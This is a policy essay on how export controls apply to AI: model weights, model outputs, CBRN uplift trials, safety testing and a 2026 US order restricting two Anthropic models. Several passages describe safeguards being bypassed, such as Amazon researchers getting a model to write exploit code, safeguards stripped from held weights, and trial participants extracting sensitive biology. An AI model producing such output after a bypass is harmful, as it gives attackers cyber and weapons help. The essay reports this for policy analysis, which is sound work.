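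The main text of BIS's latest annual report gives no total for refusals or for deemed-export licences. The number of refusals can't be calculated from the 85% approval rate for fiscal year 2023 either, because BIS also returns some applications without a decision. BIS reports that it granted companies on the Entity List only 16 new licences in the last nine months of 2025, compared with more than 2,100 under the Biden administration, mostly for the Chinese technology companies Huawei and SMIC. This drop mainly concerns computer chips.

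Deemed-export totals would also be hard to compare over time because the licensing rules have changed. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report that since October 2022 companies have not needed some licences to share advanced chip technology with Chinese nationals in the United States. Officials were therefore willing to let companies teach Chinese engineers in the United States about technology the companies could not send to China.

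GAO found in 2025 that BIS had not done any long-term workforce planning since 2016, though its workload had grown with the controls on China and Russia. BIS told the auditors that unpredictable budgets discouraged it from planning further ahead, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025). A 2002 GAO audit found that almost all deemed-export licences came with security conditions, but that the Commerce Department had no process for checking whether employers complied. The government therefore could not show that the restrictions it imposed on employers were working.

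The effect on research is harder to measure. A university can wait for a licence, exclude a foreign researcher from part of a project, or turn the project down. In 2009, a National Academies panel concluded in *Beyond "Fortress America"* that the controls were harming American science and security, because much of the best research now happened abroad and the rules made it harder for Americans to take part. Bloomfield and colleagues raise a similar concern about scientists working on defences against disease.

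Some employers also go further than the rules require. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that it had combined its export checks with its hiring paperwork and required permanent residents to show foreign passports. The company didn't need an export licence to share controlled information with them.

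## Could the rules cover AI model weights?

A model's weights fit older export control concepts better than any other part of an AI system, because they are a file. Anyone who is emailed a copy or steals one can run the model indefinitely, and the developer cannot get the file back. Sending weights from California to São Paulo is an export in the same way as sending a production drawing. The rule on encrypted storage also carries over fairly well. A developer could probably keep an encrypted backup in Ireland without exporting it, but not a working copy, because a data centre has to decrypt the weights to run the model.

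But it is much harder to say whether any entry on the control list covers them.

### Are weights "technology"?

Weights seem to fit the US definition of technology, because they are information and nobody can use a model without them. SIPRI notes that the Wassenaar Arrangement's examples of technical data include blueprints, formulae, tables and "models", so the term could conceivably cover algorithms, training data and trained AI models. The drafters presumably meant engineering models.

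The fact that people can't read model weights probably doesn't rule out controlling them, because BIS already controls gun files that are meant for a machine rather than a human reader. The objection is that an engineer can learn how to build a reactor by studying a drawing, but would learn almost nothing from a list of a trillion numbers.

The bigger obstacle is the word "required", which limits control to technology that is peculiarly responsible for a listed item's characteristics. A general-purpose model might be able to explain something about making a listed fermenter, but it uses the same weights to translate letters and write computer programs. The reactor company could separate the drawing of the vessel's interior from the drawing of its steel legs, but a developer cannot divide weights this way because training spreads what a model learns across the whole file. On an ordinary reading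 of "required", a general-purpose model is therefore not controlled technology for the fermenter or any other listed item.

SIPRI suggests looking for signs of purpose at each stage of a model's development. Basic machine-learning algorithms have so many uses that they would usually fail the "required" test, even if the finished model were controlled. Raw training data isn't inherently sensitive, but developers select, label and structure it for a purpose, so a finished data set can show what they wanted the model to do. The trained model can show this most clearly, and it might also count as software "specially designed or modified" for a listed item, which is a separate ground for control.

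Suppose the reactor company trains a small model on its own unpublished production drawings to design corrosion-resistant interiors. The model's weights would probably need a licence wherever the drawings do. SIPRI points out that many arms manufacturers also build their own data sets, which makes their models easier to classify. Its method works much less well for off-the-shelf models, which developers design to be useful for almost everything. SIPRI accepts that governments could not control every transfer of such models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. It also finds that many states are unsure how their existing rules apply to AI.

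Whether weights count as "technology" or "software" affects who can receive them without a licence. If they are software, they are more like object code than source code, and an American employer can give object code to a foreign employee in the United States without a deemed-export licence.

Catch-all controls avoid the classification problem. An American developer who knows that a customer wants its closed weights for a biological weapon needs a licence, however the weights are classified. But a vaccine company and a weapons laboratory would ask for the same file, so the developer has few clues about what the customer intends. If the developer has already published the weights, they fall outside the EAR, and only the separate rule against Americans supporting weapons programmes applies.

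### The first American control on weights

A government can avoid the "required" test by listing model weights as a controlled item themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025) did this by creating entry 4E091. BIS classed weights as technology, which the E in the entry number denotes. The entry covered the weights of any unpublished model trained with 10^26 or more mathematical operations.

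BIS called the number of operations a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. It chose 10^26 operations as the threshold because smaller models were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, while government experts expected the next generation to make dangerous activities significantly easier. Fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not.

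BIS also tried to stop companies from training a very large model, using it to generate training data for a smaller one, and exporting the smaller one without a licence. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by one other model, the developer also had to count the operations spent generating that data. If the other model's weights were unpublished too, the developer had to include the operations spent training it.

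#### The chemical and biological rationale

BIS cited several risks to justify the control, including cyberattacks, military uses and mass surveillance. It also warned that a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences could give non-experts protocols and troubleshooting help, letting them design and produce chemical or biological weapons cheaply. Novices normally need a teacher to help them troubleshoot, so troubleshooting help is the most worrying kind if tacit knowledge is what holds weapons programmes back.

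Developers usually add safeguards that make a model refuse such requests, but BIS noted that someone who has the weights can remove them more easily. A terrorist group that obtained the weights could keep the model's full abilities permanently. This is a good argument for treating weights more strictly than access to a model that its developer can monitor and cut off. BIS placed no new restrictions on that kind of access.

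The weapons rationale had little effect on the entry, though. BIS gave regional stability and anti-terrorism as the formal reasons for control, rather than chemical and biological weapons, and the entry's terms did not depend on whether a model contained biological knowledge.

#### Favoured countries and foreign employees

Exporters needed a licence for every destination, but an exception covered companies based in 18 favoured places, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. American companies and companies from the favoured places could also hold weights in most other countries if they took specified security measures. BIS would refuse licences for other recipients by default. An American developer that took these measures could have run its model in its own data centre in Brazil, but probably could not have got a licence to give the weights to a Brazilian company.

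The favoured group was less than half the size of the Australia Group. Mexico, for example, belongs to the Australia Group, but BIS would have applied a presumption of denial to any application for a licence to export a large model's weights to a Mexican vaccine maker.

BIS was less strict about individuals, and waived the deemed-export requirement for people who worked for companies based in the United States or a favoured country. The Brazilian postdoc who needs a licence to read a reactor drawing could have worked on the weights at an American AI company without one. This makes some sense, because an engineer can remember a drawing when she goes home but can't memorise a trillion numbers. She could still steal a copy, but preventing that is more a job for the company's security staff than for a licensing officer.

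The rule did less to prevent theft inside the United States. A licence requirement would not stop a foreign spy from copying a model's weights. BIS could attach security conditions to exports, but those conditions did not apply to a developer that kept its weights in California.

#### Published weights and further training

BIS exempted all open-weight models. It knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations at the time, and it judged that the benefits of open weights to small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risks for now. A developer that needed a licence to send its weights to a customer could therefore have avoided the requirement by publishing them.

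Manufacturers have little reason to use this loophole, but some AI companies give weights away to win users. Commercial secrecy therefore protects weights much less reliably than it protects industrial know-how.

A company could also take an open-weight model, train it further and keep the result private. BIS exempted the new version unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of a benchmark figure, whichever was higher. The benchmark was roughly the number of operations needed to match the best open-weight model. (BIS's introduction to the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the entry itself has 2.5.)

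For example, suppose the best open-weight model had taken 9 × 10^25 operations to train. A company that trained it further with 2 × 10^25 operations would have passed the 10^26 threshold, but could still have exported the weights freely. If it had used 4 × 10^25 more operations instead, it would have needed a licence.

Closed models that needed fewer operations than the benchmark were also exempt, because a hostile buyer would have had no reason to steal a model worse than one it could download for free. The effective threshold would have risen as open-weight models improved.

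#### Models trained abroad

The control also applied to foreign developers. If a French company trained a large enough model in France on advanced chips covered by US export rules, including chips made abroad with American technology, BIS treated the weights as subject to US law. The company would have needed a US licence to sell them to a Brazilian customer. BIS believed that nobody could train a model of this size without such chips, so in principle the rule covered every developer in the world.

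BIS also warned American cloud companies about customers that were US subsidiaries of foreign firms. If the parent company was outside the favoured countries, the cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the finished weights.

### Two dates for the end of 4E091

No company ever had to comply with this control. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but BIS gave exporters until 15 May to comply. On 13 May BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule. The bureau's head, Jeffery Kessler, told enforcement staff not to enforce it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

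The entry stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months after that announcement, though many accounts treat the announcement as the end of the control. ChinaTalk (2026), for instance, dates the rescission to May 2025. The Commerce Department told GAO that it had only begun the process of rescinding the rule. GAO accepted this, but it also decided that the instruction not to enforce was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress. Pillsbury, a law firm, noted that BIS had not sent the instruction to Congress.

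BIS then submitted a final rule for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In mid-2026, the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) wrote that the old rule had still not been formally rescinded.

The Bureau of Industry and Security formally removed the control on model weights in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about foreign companies' remote use of computing power. Holland & Knight report that the rule removed both the entry for weights and the provision covering foreign models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that it took effect on 19 November 2026.

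BIS never enforced 4E091, so there is no licensing record from which to judge whether it would have worked. The closed weights of a large American model now probably fall into the residual class, EAR99, so a developer can send them to most countries without a licence, subject to restrictions on end uses and end users. BIS can still send an is-informed letter to a particular company.

### China's draft controls

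On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement 48, a proposal to add 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted technology exports. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), 23 of them concern AI. Companies would need a licence to export the "core technology" of a large model if it meets any one of three tests:

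- its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights)
- its capability is at a "global leading" level, which means a place in the world's top ten.

In the Chinese draft, core technology includes a model's weights, source code and architecture, and methods for training and running it efficiently. The American entry covered only the weights, which are enough to run a model but not to learn how to build the next one. The Chinese draft is therefore closer to the traditional idea of controlling production know-how.

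The licence requirement is not yet in force. The comment period closed on 15 November, and five days later Akin still described the changes as a proposal with an unsettled scope. But a duty to register exports of the listed technologies began on 16 October and lasts until the final list takes effect. It applies when a company licenses weights to a foreign user, sells the technology abroad or comes under foreign control, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Chinese law firm's note. It also covers exports that had started but not finished by 16 October. Registering an export notifies the ministry but does not by itself count as a licence application.

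Like the American rule, the draft leaves out technology that is already public. The draft is less clear about new open-weight releases. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that exports involving open-source AI could receive automatic licences, which suggests that a developer might still have to apply before publishing. BIS required no such application. ChinaTalk points out that Chinese companies now have a reason to publish their largest models before the rules become final.

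The commerce ministry justified the controls by citing possible attacks on critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems. In ChinaTalk's view, the controls on leading models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property. Neither explanation mentions chemical or biological weapons. The same announcement proposes a much more direct control for pathogens, a ban on exporting specified technology for genetically modifying them, according to National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026).

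Besides its three size and ranking tests, the draft has tests based on training data. A company could not export a model trained on what China classes as "core data", and it would usually need a licence to export one trained on "important data", data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal note that this could apply even if the data never leaves China. A model could be exempt from the "important data" test if such data made up no more than 0.1% of its training data and it met several other conditions. No other part of the American or Chinese rules on large models depends on the content of the training data. If officials classed certain pathogen research as important data, even a small model trained on it could need a licence.

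### What the thresholds measure

BIS explained how to estimate the number of operations used to train a language model. The model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to produce an output and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights, so the total is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens.

Many recent models are "sparse", which means they use only some of their parameters for each token. Only those active parameters count in the formula. Suppose a sparse model has 2 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, and its developer trains it on 40 trillion tokens:

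6 × (5 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

That is about an eighth of the 10^26 threshold, so the model does not meet the compute test that both governments chose. To reach the threshold, the developer would have to train it on about 333 trillion tokens. The model does meet China's parameter test, because it has exactly 2 trillion parameters. If it used all of them for every token, training would take 40 times as many operations, and the model would easily meet both tests.

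The results for two other imaginary models are quite different. The second and third models in this table are "dense", meaning that they use every parameter for every token.

| Model | Training operations | At least 10^26? | At least 2 trillion parameters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse: 2 trillion parameters, 50 billion active, 40 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| Dense: 400 billion parameters, 42 trillion tokens | 1.0 × 10^26 | Yes | No |
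| Small biological model: 7 billion parameters, 3 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10^23 | No | No |

The first two tests give different results in practice. ChinaTalk, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, reports that no Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 had reached 10^26 operations. The highest total was about 2 × 10^25. But four Chinese models had more than 2 trillion parameters. Chinese developers are short of computing power and often build sparse models to save it, so the compute test makes their models look weaker than they are.

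These thresholds don't measure how much information about weapons a model contains. The number of operations is a rough guide to general ability, but a model trained with 10^26 operations would meet the test even if its developer had removed the dangerous biology from its training data. The number of parameters is an even weaker guide because it is a design choice, and a developer could stop at 1.9 trillion and lose very little.

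Small biological models are the most awkward case. BIS's example of the danger was a model trained on chemical or biological data, but a specialised model can be useful when trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had allowed for this by setting a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than the general one. BIS included no such lower threshold in 4E091.

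China's ranking test at least measures performance, but of almost any kind. The draft counts overall ability, specialised skills, how often people use the model, training efficiency and safety. A model could therefore need a licence because it ranks among the world's ten best at refusing dangerous requests. It could also stop needing one when rivals overtake it, even though its weights, and any knowledge of pathogens they contain, had not changed. The draft does not specify whose rankings count, and rankings often disagree.

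Export control has always relied on imperfect measurements, such as the size of a chemical reactor. A reactor's volume sets a stable limit on how much chemical it can make, but the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls whenever developers find a more efficient method. A fixed computing threshold therefore gradually misses more of the models that matter. BIS acknowledged that better measures might become available.

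A compute threshold could still work as a first filter if officials then tested what each model above it could do. BIS planned no such tests under 4E091. Its review of applications focused on whether the recipient might pass the weights on and how well it would protect them. A control closer to the traditional lists would depend on how much a model helps a novice work with listed chemicals and pathogens. Officials would have to test this before export, on a version of the model with its safeguards removed, because anyone who receives the weights can remove the safeguards.

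## Could the rules cover what an AI model tells its users?

A developer that keeps a closed model's weights in California can still pass know-how to people abroad, because they receive the model's answers over the internet. Suppose the reactor company refuses to send its production drawing to the customer in São Paulo, and he asks an American AI model how to make the reactor's corrosion-resistant interior instead. If the answer is correct and detailed enough, he may have received know-how that the company would have needed a licence to give him.

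Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing US law already covers such answers. The argument has four steps:

1. The law defines controlled know-how by its content, whoever or whatever produced it.
2. AI models can produce that content.
3. Sending it to a foreign user is an export or a release.
4. The company that provides the model is therefore the exporter.

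If all four are right, the largest AI companies may already be exporting controlled know-how without licences.

Neither the EAR's definition of technology nor the ITAR's definition of technical data mentions an author, so both could cover text written by an AI model. But the EAR control only technology "required" for controlled items, which excludes most answers about general chemistry. Wrong answers are also hard to classify. If a model invents a faulty process for lining a reactor, that information isn't needed to make one. The ITAR may still cover such an answer, since the court in Roth's case counted early research data as technical data long before there was a working product.

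### The Law Reform Institute's tests

Evidence for the second step comes from the Law Reform Institute, a US organisation whose president, Tim Schnabel, spent a decade as a State Department attorney. The institute worked with an expert who had assessed for the State Department whether items fell under the ITAR, and tested publicly available models from four leading US developers on several categories of the US Munitions List. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category.

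The institute asked plain questions and did not use "jailbreaks", which are ways of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. A determined user would probably have obtained more.

The tests were only a proof of concept, though. They showed that models can produce such information but didn't measure how often they do, and nobody built the items to check that the answers were right. The institute has sensibly kept the categories secret to avoid helping anyone evade the rules, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the answers concerned chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The tests also covered only the State Department's list, while much of the know-how about dangerous chemicals and microbes is on the Commerce Department's list.

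### Is an assembled answer "published"?

Models learn largely from public material, so many of their answers repeat published information, which the EAR do not control. Answers that combine facts from many sources are harder to classify. Just Security argues that a model can turn scattered public information into guidance that appears in none of the original sources, and that this guidance does not necessarily count as published.

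Judge Warren in 1979 and the Dutch court in 2013 both treated a skilful combination of public facts as new, but neither was applying the EAR. The EAR could reasonably be read to separate arranging facts from adding to them. If every step is in a public source and the model only puts the steps in order, the answer arguably contains only published technology, even if it saves the user months of reading. If the model fills a gap that no source covers, that part is new. Models can do this. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 devised improvements to a routine DNA-copying procedure that made it 79 times as efficient. But a provider would have to search the literature to find out which kind of answer its model had given.

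The ITAR's "public domain" exclusion is narrower, so the State Department could still control missile data that a model repeats from a website anyone can read, if the website's owner never got approval to post it.

Just Security also argues that an answer written for one user isn't available to the public. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a provider that lets anyone ask gives the public access to the model rather than to that particular answer. Under the EAR, a provider could in theory solve this by posting every answer on an open website, which would be far worse for security.

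### Who is the exporter?

Sending an answer to a user in São Paulo fits BIS's definition of an export, and showing the same answer to a Brazilian on a visa in Boston looks like a deemed export. The lack of a human employee in the exchange probably doesn't change this, since automation would hardly exempt a company that emailed its drawings to anyone who asked.

The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority "to determine and control the sending of items out of the United States". The user is the recipient, so he can't be the exporter. Just Security therefore identifies the exporter as the company that built the model and gave him access, since it decides who may use the model and what the safeguards block. Bloomfield and colleagues agree that the developer or deployer could be responsible, but two of them work at the Law Reform Institute, so their opinion is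 not independent.

An AI company could object that it never saw the answer, but that defense is weaker for it than for a telephone company. A telephone company isn't liable when an engineer describes a drawing over its lines, but it only carries what the engineer says, whereas the AI company's own product composes the answer.

Responsibility is less clear when another business provides the developer's model to users. Suppose the reactor company builds a customer-service assistant on someone else's model and gives it access to the company's unpublished manuals. The reactor company is probably the exporter, because it chooses the users and supplies the controlled information. With an open-weight model, users can run their own copies, so the developer doesn't send them any answers. Liability for outputs would therefore fall on companies that can monitor their models, and largely not on those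 that have released the weights.

Civil liability is strict, so a provider could face a penalty even if the user tricked the model. A criminal case would be much harder to bring, because prosecutors would have to show that the provider wilfully broke the rules when nobody at the company had read the answer. When Just Security published its article, neither the State Department nor BIS had issued authoritative guidance on these questions.

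### Why providers cannot check every answer

An expert may need hours to classify a technical document, but a model answers its users in seconds. *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes an informal attempt to automate classification. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 sample items and a tool for looking up federal regulations. The model could search the rules, but it sometimes relied on hints in the question, such as a description that quoted the same figures as the control entry. Real conversations contain fewer such hints and much more irrelevant detail.

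The provider would also need to know who is asking and where they are. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, need one for a South African in the United States, and be forbidden for a Russian in Russia. Under the ITAR, the provider would have to know every citizenship the user had ever held. Users can lie about their citizenship or disguise their location. In June 2026 BIS ordered the AI developer Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone, according to the policy analysts Graylin and Rosenwasser.

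If a provider instead made its model refuse every question that might touch a controlled subject, engineers would find it nearly useless, because the two control lists cover so much of aerospace, electronics and manufacturing. They could turn to Chinese models without comparable restrictions. Just Security recommends that the government concentrate on the most sensitive subjects, accept that filters will sometimes fail, and consider what foreign models can already do.

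Refusing everyone is more practical for chemical and biological weapons, because the range of answers to block is much narrower. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes automated filters that monitor questions and answers and block a small class of harmful information. The filters work without checking anyone's nationality. But they also keep the know-how from American and Dutch scientists who could lawfully receive it without a licence, so they work more like a secrecy rule than an export control.

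### Knowing help to a weapons programme

CSET argues that the government can address much of the danger without classifying a model's answers. The catch-all rules already apply to a provider that knows a foreign user is working on a biological weapon. An American who uses an AI model from any country to help develop such a weapon breaks the rule on US persons, even if the model's answers contain only published material. Under the ITAR, an American who uses a model to help a foreigner design a listed weapon needs permission, even if no rule controls the model itself.

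In December 2022, Congress authorized BIS to restrict American support for any foreign military, security or intelligence service. Before that, BIS could restrict support only for military intelligence services. CSET sees using this power as an option if officials can't define dangerous AI systems precisely enough to list them.

CSET also argues that these rules raise no prior-restraint problem, because they regulate what Americans do and not what information they release. That seems too confident for a service that consists of answering questions. *Holder* is a better defence, because the Supreme Court upheld the ban on training terrorist groups in that case while accepting that it restricted speech.

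The rules depend on what a provider knows about a user, and a provider with millions of users knows very little about most of them. It may be sure that some user wants a weapon without being aware of a high probability that any particular user does. If its monitoring flags a conversation, the provider has a red flag and must resolve it before going on. A patient user who divides his project into ordinary-looking questions may never raise a red flag. A provider that doesn't monitor will see fewer red flags, though BIS could treat a policy of not monitoring as deliberate ignorance.

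BIS can supply the missing knowledge by sending the provider a letter about a particular user, if it knows which account belongs to that user. CSET acknowledges that the rules also don't reach foreigners abroad who use foreign models, or activity among Americans that takes place wholly inside the United States.

Under these rules, a provider could be liable for a single answer about a listed item, even if it never noticed the answer, but not for months of general laboratory coaching to a weapons programme that it failed to recognise. How much this gap matters depends on whether such coaching actually helps a weapons programme.

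### Trials with novices

Researchers have begun to test this by giving some people AI models and others only the internet. The clearest benefits so far are in work done at a desk. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. They also beat experts, who had only the internet and 15 to 30 minutes a question, on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison.

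The samples were small. Ten people without a science background did most of the written tasks, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people with programming experience typically did one coding task each. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not using the models' full abilities. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

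Trials of weapons planning have given mixed results. In one, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Biodefence experts gave much higher marks to participants who had used the company's Claude 4 models with the safeguards removed, and found fewer critical failures in their plans.

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, ran a much larger trial for Amazon with the consultancy Nemesys Insights. In it, 527 non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. (Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.) The nuclear task was to acquire and smuggle material. Some participants used only internet search, some had an unreleased model from the start, and others wrote a plan without the model and revised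 it with the model the next day. Specialists graded the plans without knowing how each had been produced.

Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the marking scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Only the improvement in radiological plans met all three criteria. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and in a repeat of the test the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

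The biological plans improved the least, which is nearly the opposite of Anthropic's finding. The companies used different models, tasks and standards, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The specialists rated the model's teaching as expert-level in 69% of the chemical cases, but the chemical plans did not improve enough to pass. Nobody carried out the plans, so all the scores are experts' guesses about what would have worked.

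In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with practical laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants tried to learn basic techniques and produce a harmless virus. Nobody taught them or told them which materials to use.

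Only four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69% of people with models succeeded and 55% of those without did. If models made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear about 6% of the time. People with models also tended to get further through the procedures before they failed. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were consistent with anything from a moderately lower chance of success to one 2.6 times as high.

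So few people finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. The results make a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, at least for novices with a few hours of training in how to use them, but they do not show that models are useless in a laboratory.

### Information and know-how

The trials fit the idea that tacit knowledge limits what a novice can do with written instructions, because models helped a great deal with answering questions but much less with laboratory work. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

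But the barrier may be lower than many scholars have assumed. Even without models, far more people managed to grow cells than Hong and colleagues had expected. Anthropic found no benefit from its model in an earlier pilot with only eight people and fairly basic tasks, but everyone did surprisingly well.

These results also suggest that export law targets the wrong kind of answer. Growing cells is a general skill used in thousands of ordinary laboratories, so the "required" test probably leaves it uncontrolled. But a model that corrects a beginner's technique could help a weapons programme more than one that gives a controlled procedure the beginner can't carry out.

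*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that people with some training may gain more than novices, since they can ask more precise questions and recognise a bad answer. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* calls for new study designs to measure the benefit to experts. It adds that nobody yet knows whether randomised trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects. The models in the laboratory trial are also well over a year old, and newer ones are considerably more capable.

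### When export rules hinder safety testing

Before releasing a model, developers need to know what users could learn from it, and export rules can make that harder to find out. Testers try to get dangerous answers from the model, then share the questions, answers and reports with each other. Many of the best specialists are foreign. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a tester who shows a controlled answer to a British colleague in San Francisco makes a deemed export. The same applies inside AI companies, where foreign employees may use models before safeguards are added.

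The EAR are manageable for many teams, because people from Australia Group countries generally need no licence for this technology. The ITAR are the bigger obstacle, because a company needs permission to share technical data about military biological agents even with close allies. Permission can take a month or more, while companies try to finish their tests in weeks. A company can delay its model, leave out foreign specialists, or risk breaking the law. It could take its results outside the EAR by publishing them, but publishing dangerous answers would defeat the purpose of the tests.

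American testers might also wonder whether they break the US-person rule by persuading a model to describe part of a biological weapons project. Bloomfield and colleagues think testers clearly don't, but want BIS to confirm this.

In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". It asked for a general authorisation to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without individual licences. Bloomfield and colleagues propose guidance on which licences to use, guaranteed response times, and narrow exemptions under both sets of rules. To qualify for an exemption, an organisation might have to screen its staff, use foreign specialists only from low-risk countries, keep records for officials to inspect, and accept regular audits.

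These proposals seem reasonable, but it is hard to tell how much testing the rules have prevented. OpenAI's complaint is evidence of a real difficulty, though companies have an interest in lighter regulation. Both departments can already issue licences that cover repeated transfers to named people for several years, which should suit an evaluator who works with the same company on every model. The delay matters most when a company needs a new specialist quickly.

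An exemption would also have to leave the provider responsible for the answers its released model gives the public. Bloomfield and colleagues note that the threat of liability for answers containing controlled information gives companies a reason to test their models thoroughly.

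## Is using a model remotely an export? The June 2026 order to Anthropic

For years, American companies have let foreign customers use software over the internet without an export licence, because BIS had said in three advisory opinions that they did not need one. An advisory opinion is BIS's answer to a particular company's question about its own plans.

In October 2008 a company asked whether renting out computing power was an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied that it was a service outside the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. It also was not the exporter of the results its customers produced on its machines, because the customers got the main benefit from them.

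BIS kept some control. A provider that sent its customers unpublished manuals, or taught them how to use the service, could be exporting technology. Under the rule on US persons, a provider also needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly help a chemical or biological weapons programme anywhere in the world.

*What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud* (deButts, 2014) explains that in 2011 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added that there is no deemed export of customers' files when a foreign technician maintains the cloud company's servers that hold them. The third opinion, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), dealt with programs that customers run on the seller's server without downloading them. BIS found no export of software, so a seller could let even foreign government agencies use certain controlled encryption programs this way without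 a licence. But it said there "may be export of technology in this context".

That caveat matters for AI. In the 2009 case, the customers brought their own data, and the provider could not see which programs they ran. An AI company, by contrast, supplies the model, can read the questions, and returns answers generated by the model. The opinions are therefore good evidence that using a model does not export the model, but they leave open whether an answer can be an export.

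### From the first letter to the end of the controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Such letters usually name particular customers, but this one required a licence for access to either model by any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for everyone because it could not separate foreign users from Americans. Its other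 models stayed available.

The shutdown affected many people who were not suspected of any wrongdoing. Americans lost access even though the order did not apply to them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had been testing the models, also lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes its main terms. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, or to foreign employees of those organisations or of Anthropic itself. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

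The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained limited to selected organisations, as it had been before the order. By then Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards and promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

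### Two accounts of what went wrong

The government's concern was hacking, not chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the administration's side as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. He described the bypass as serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable, and the order as a reluctant last resort.

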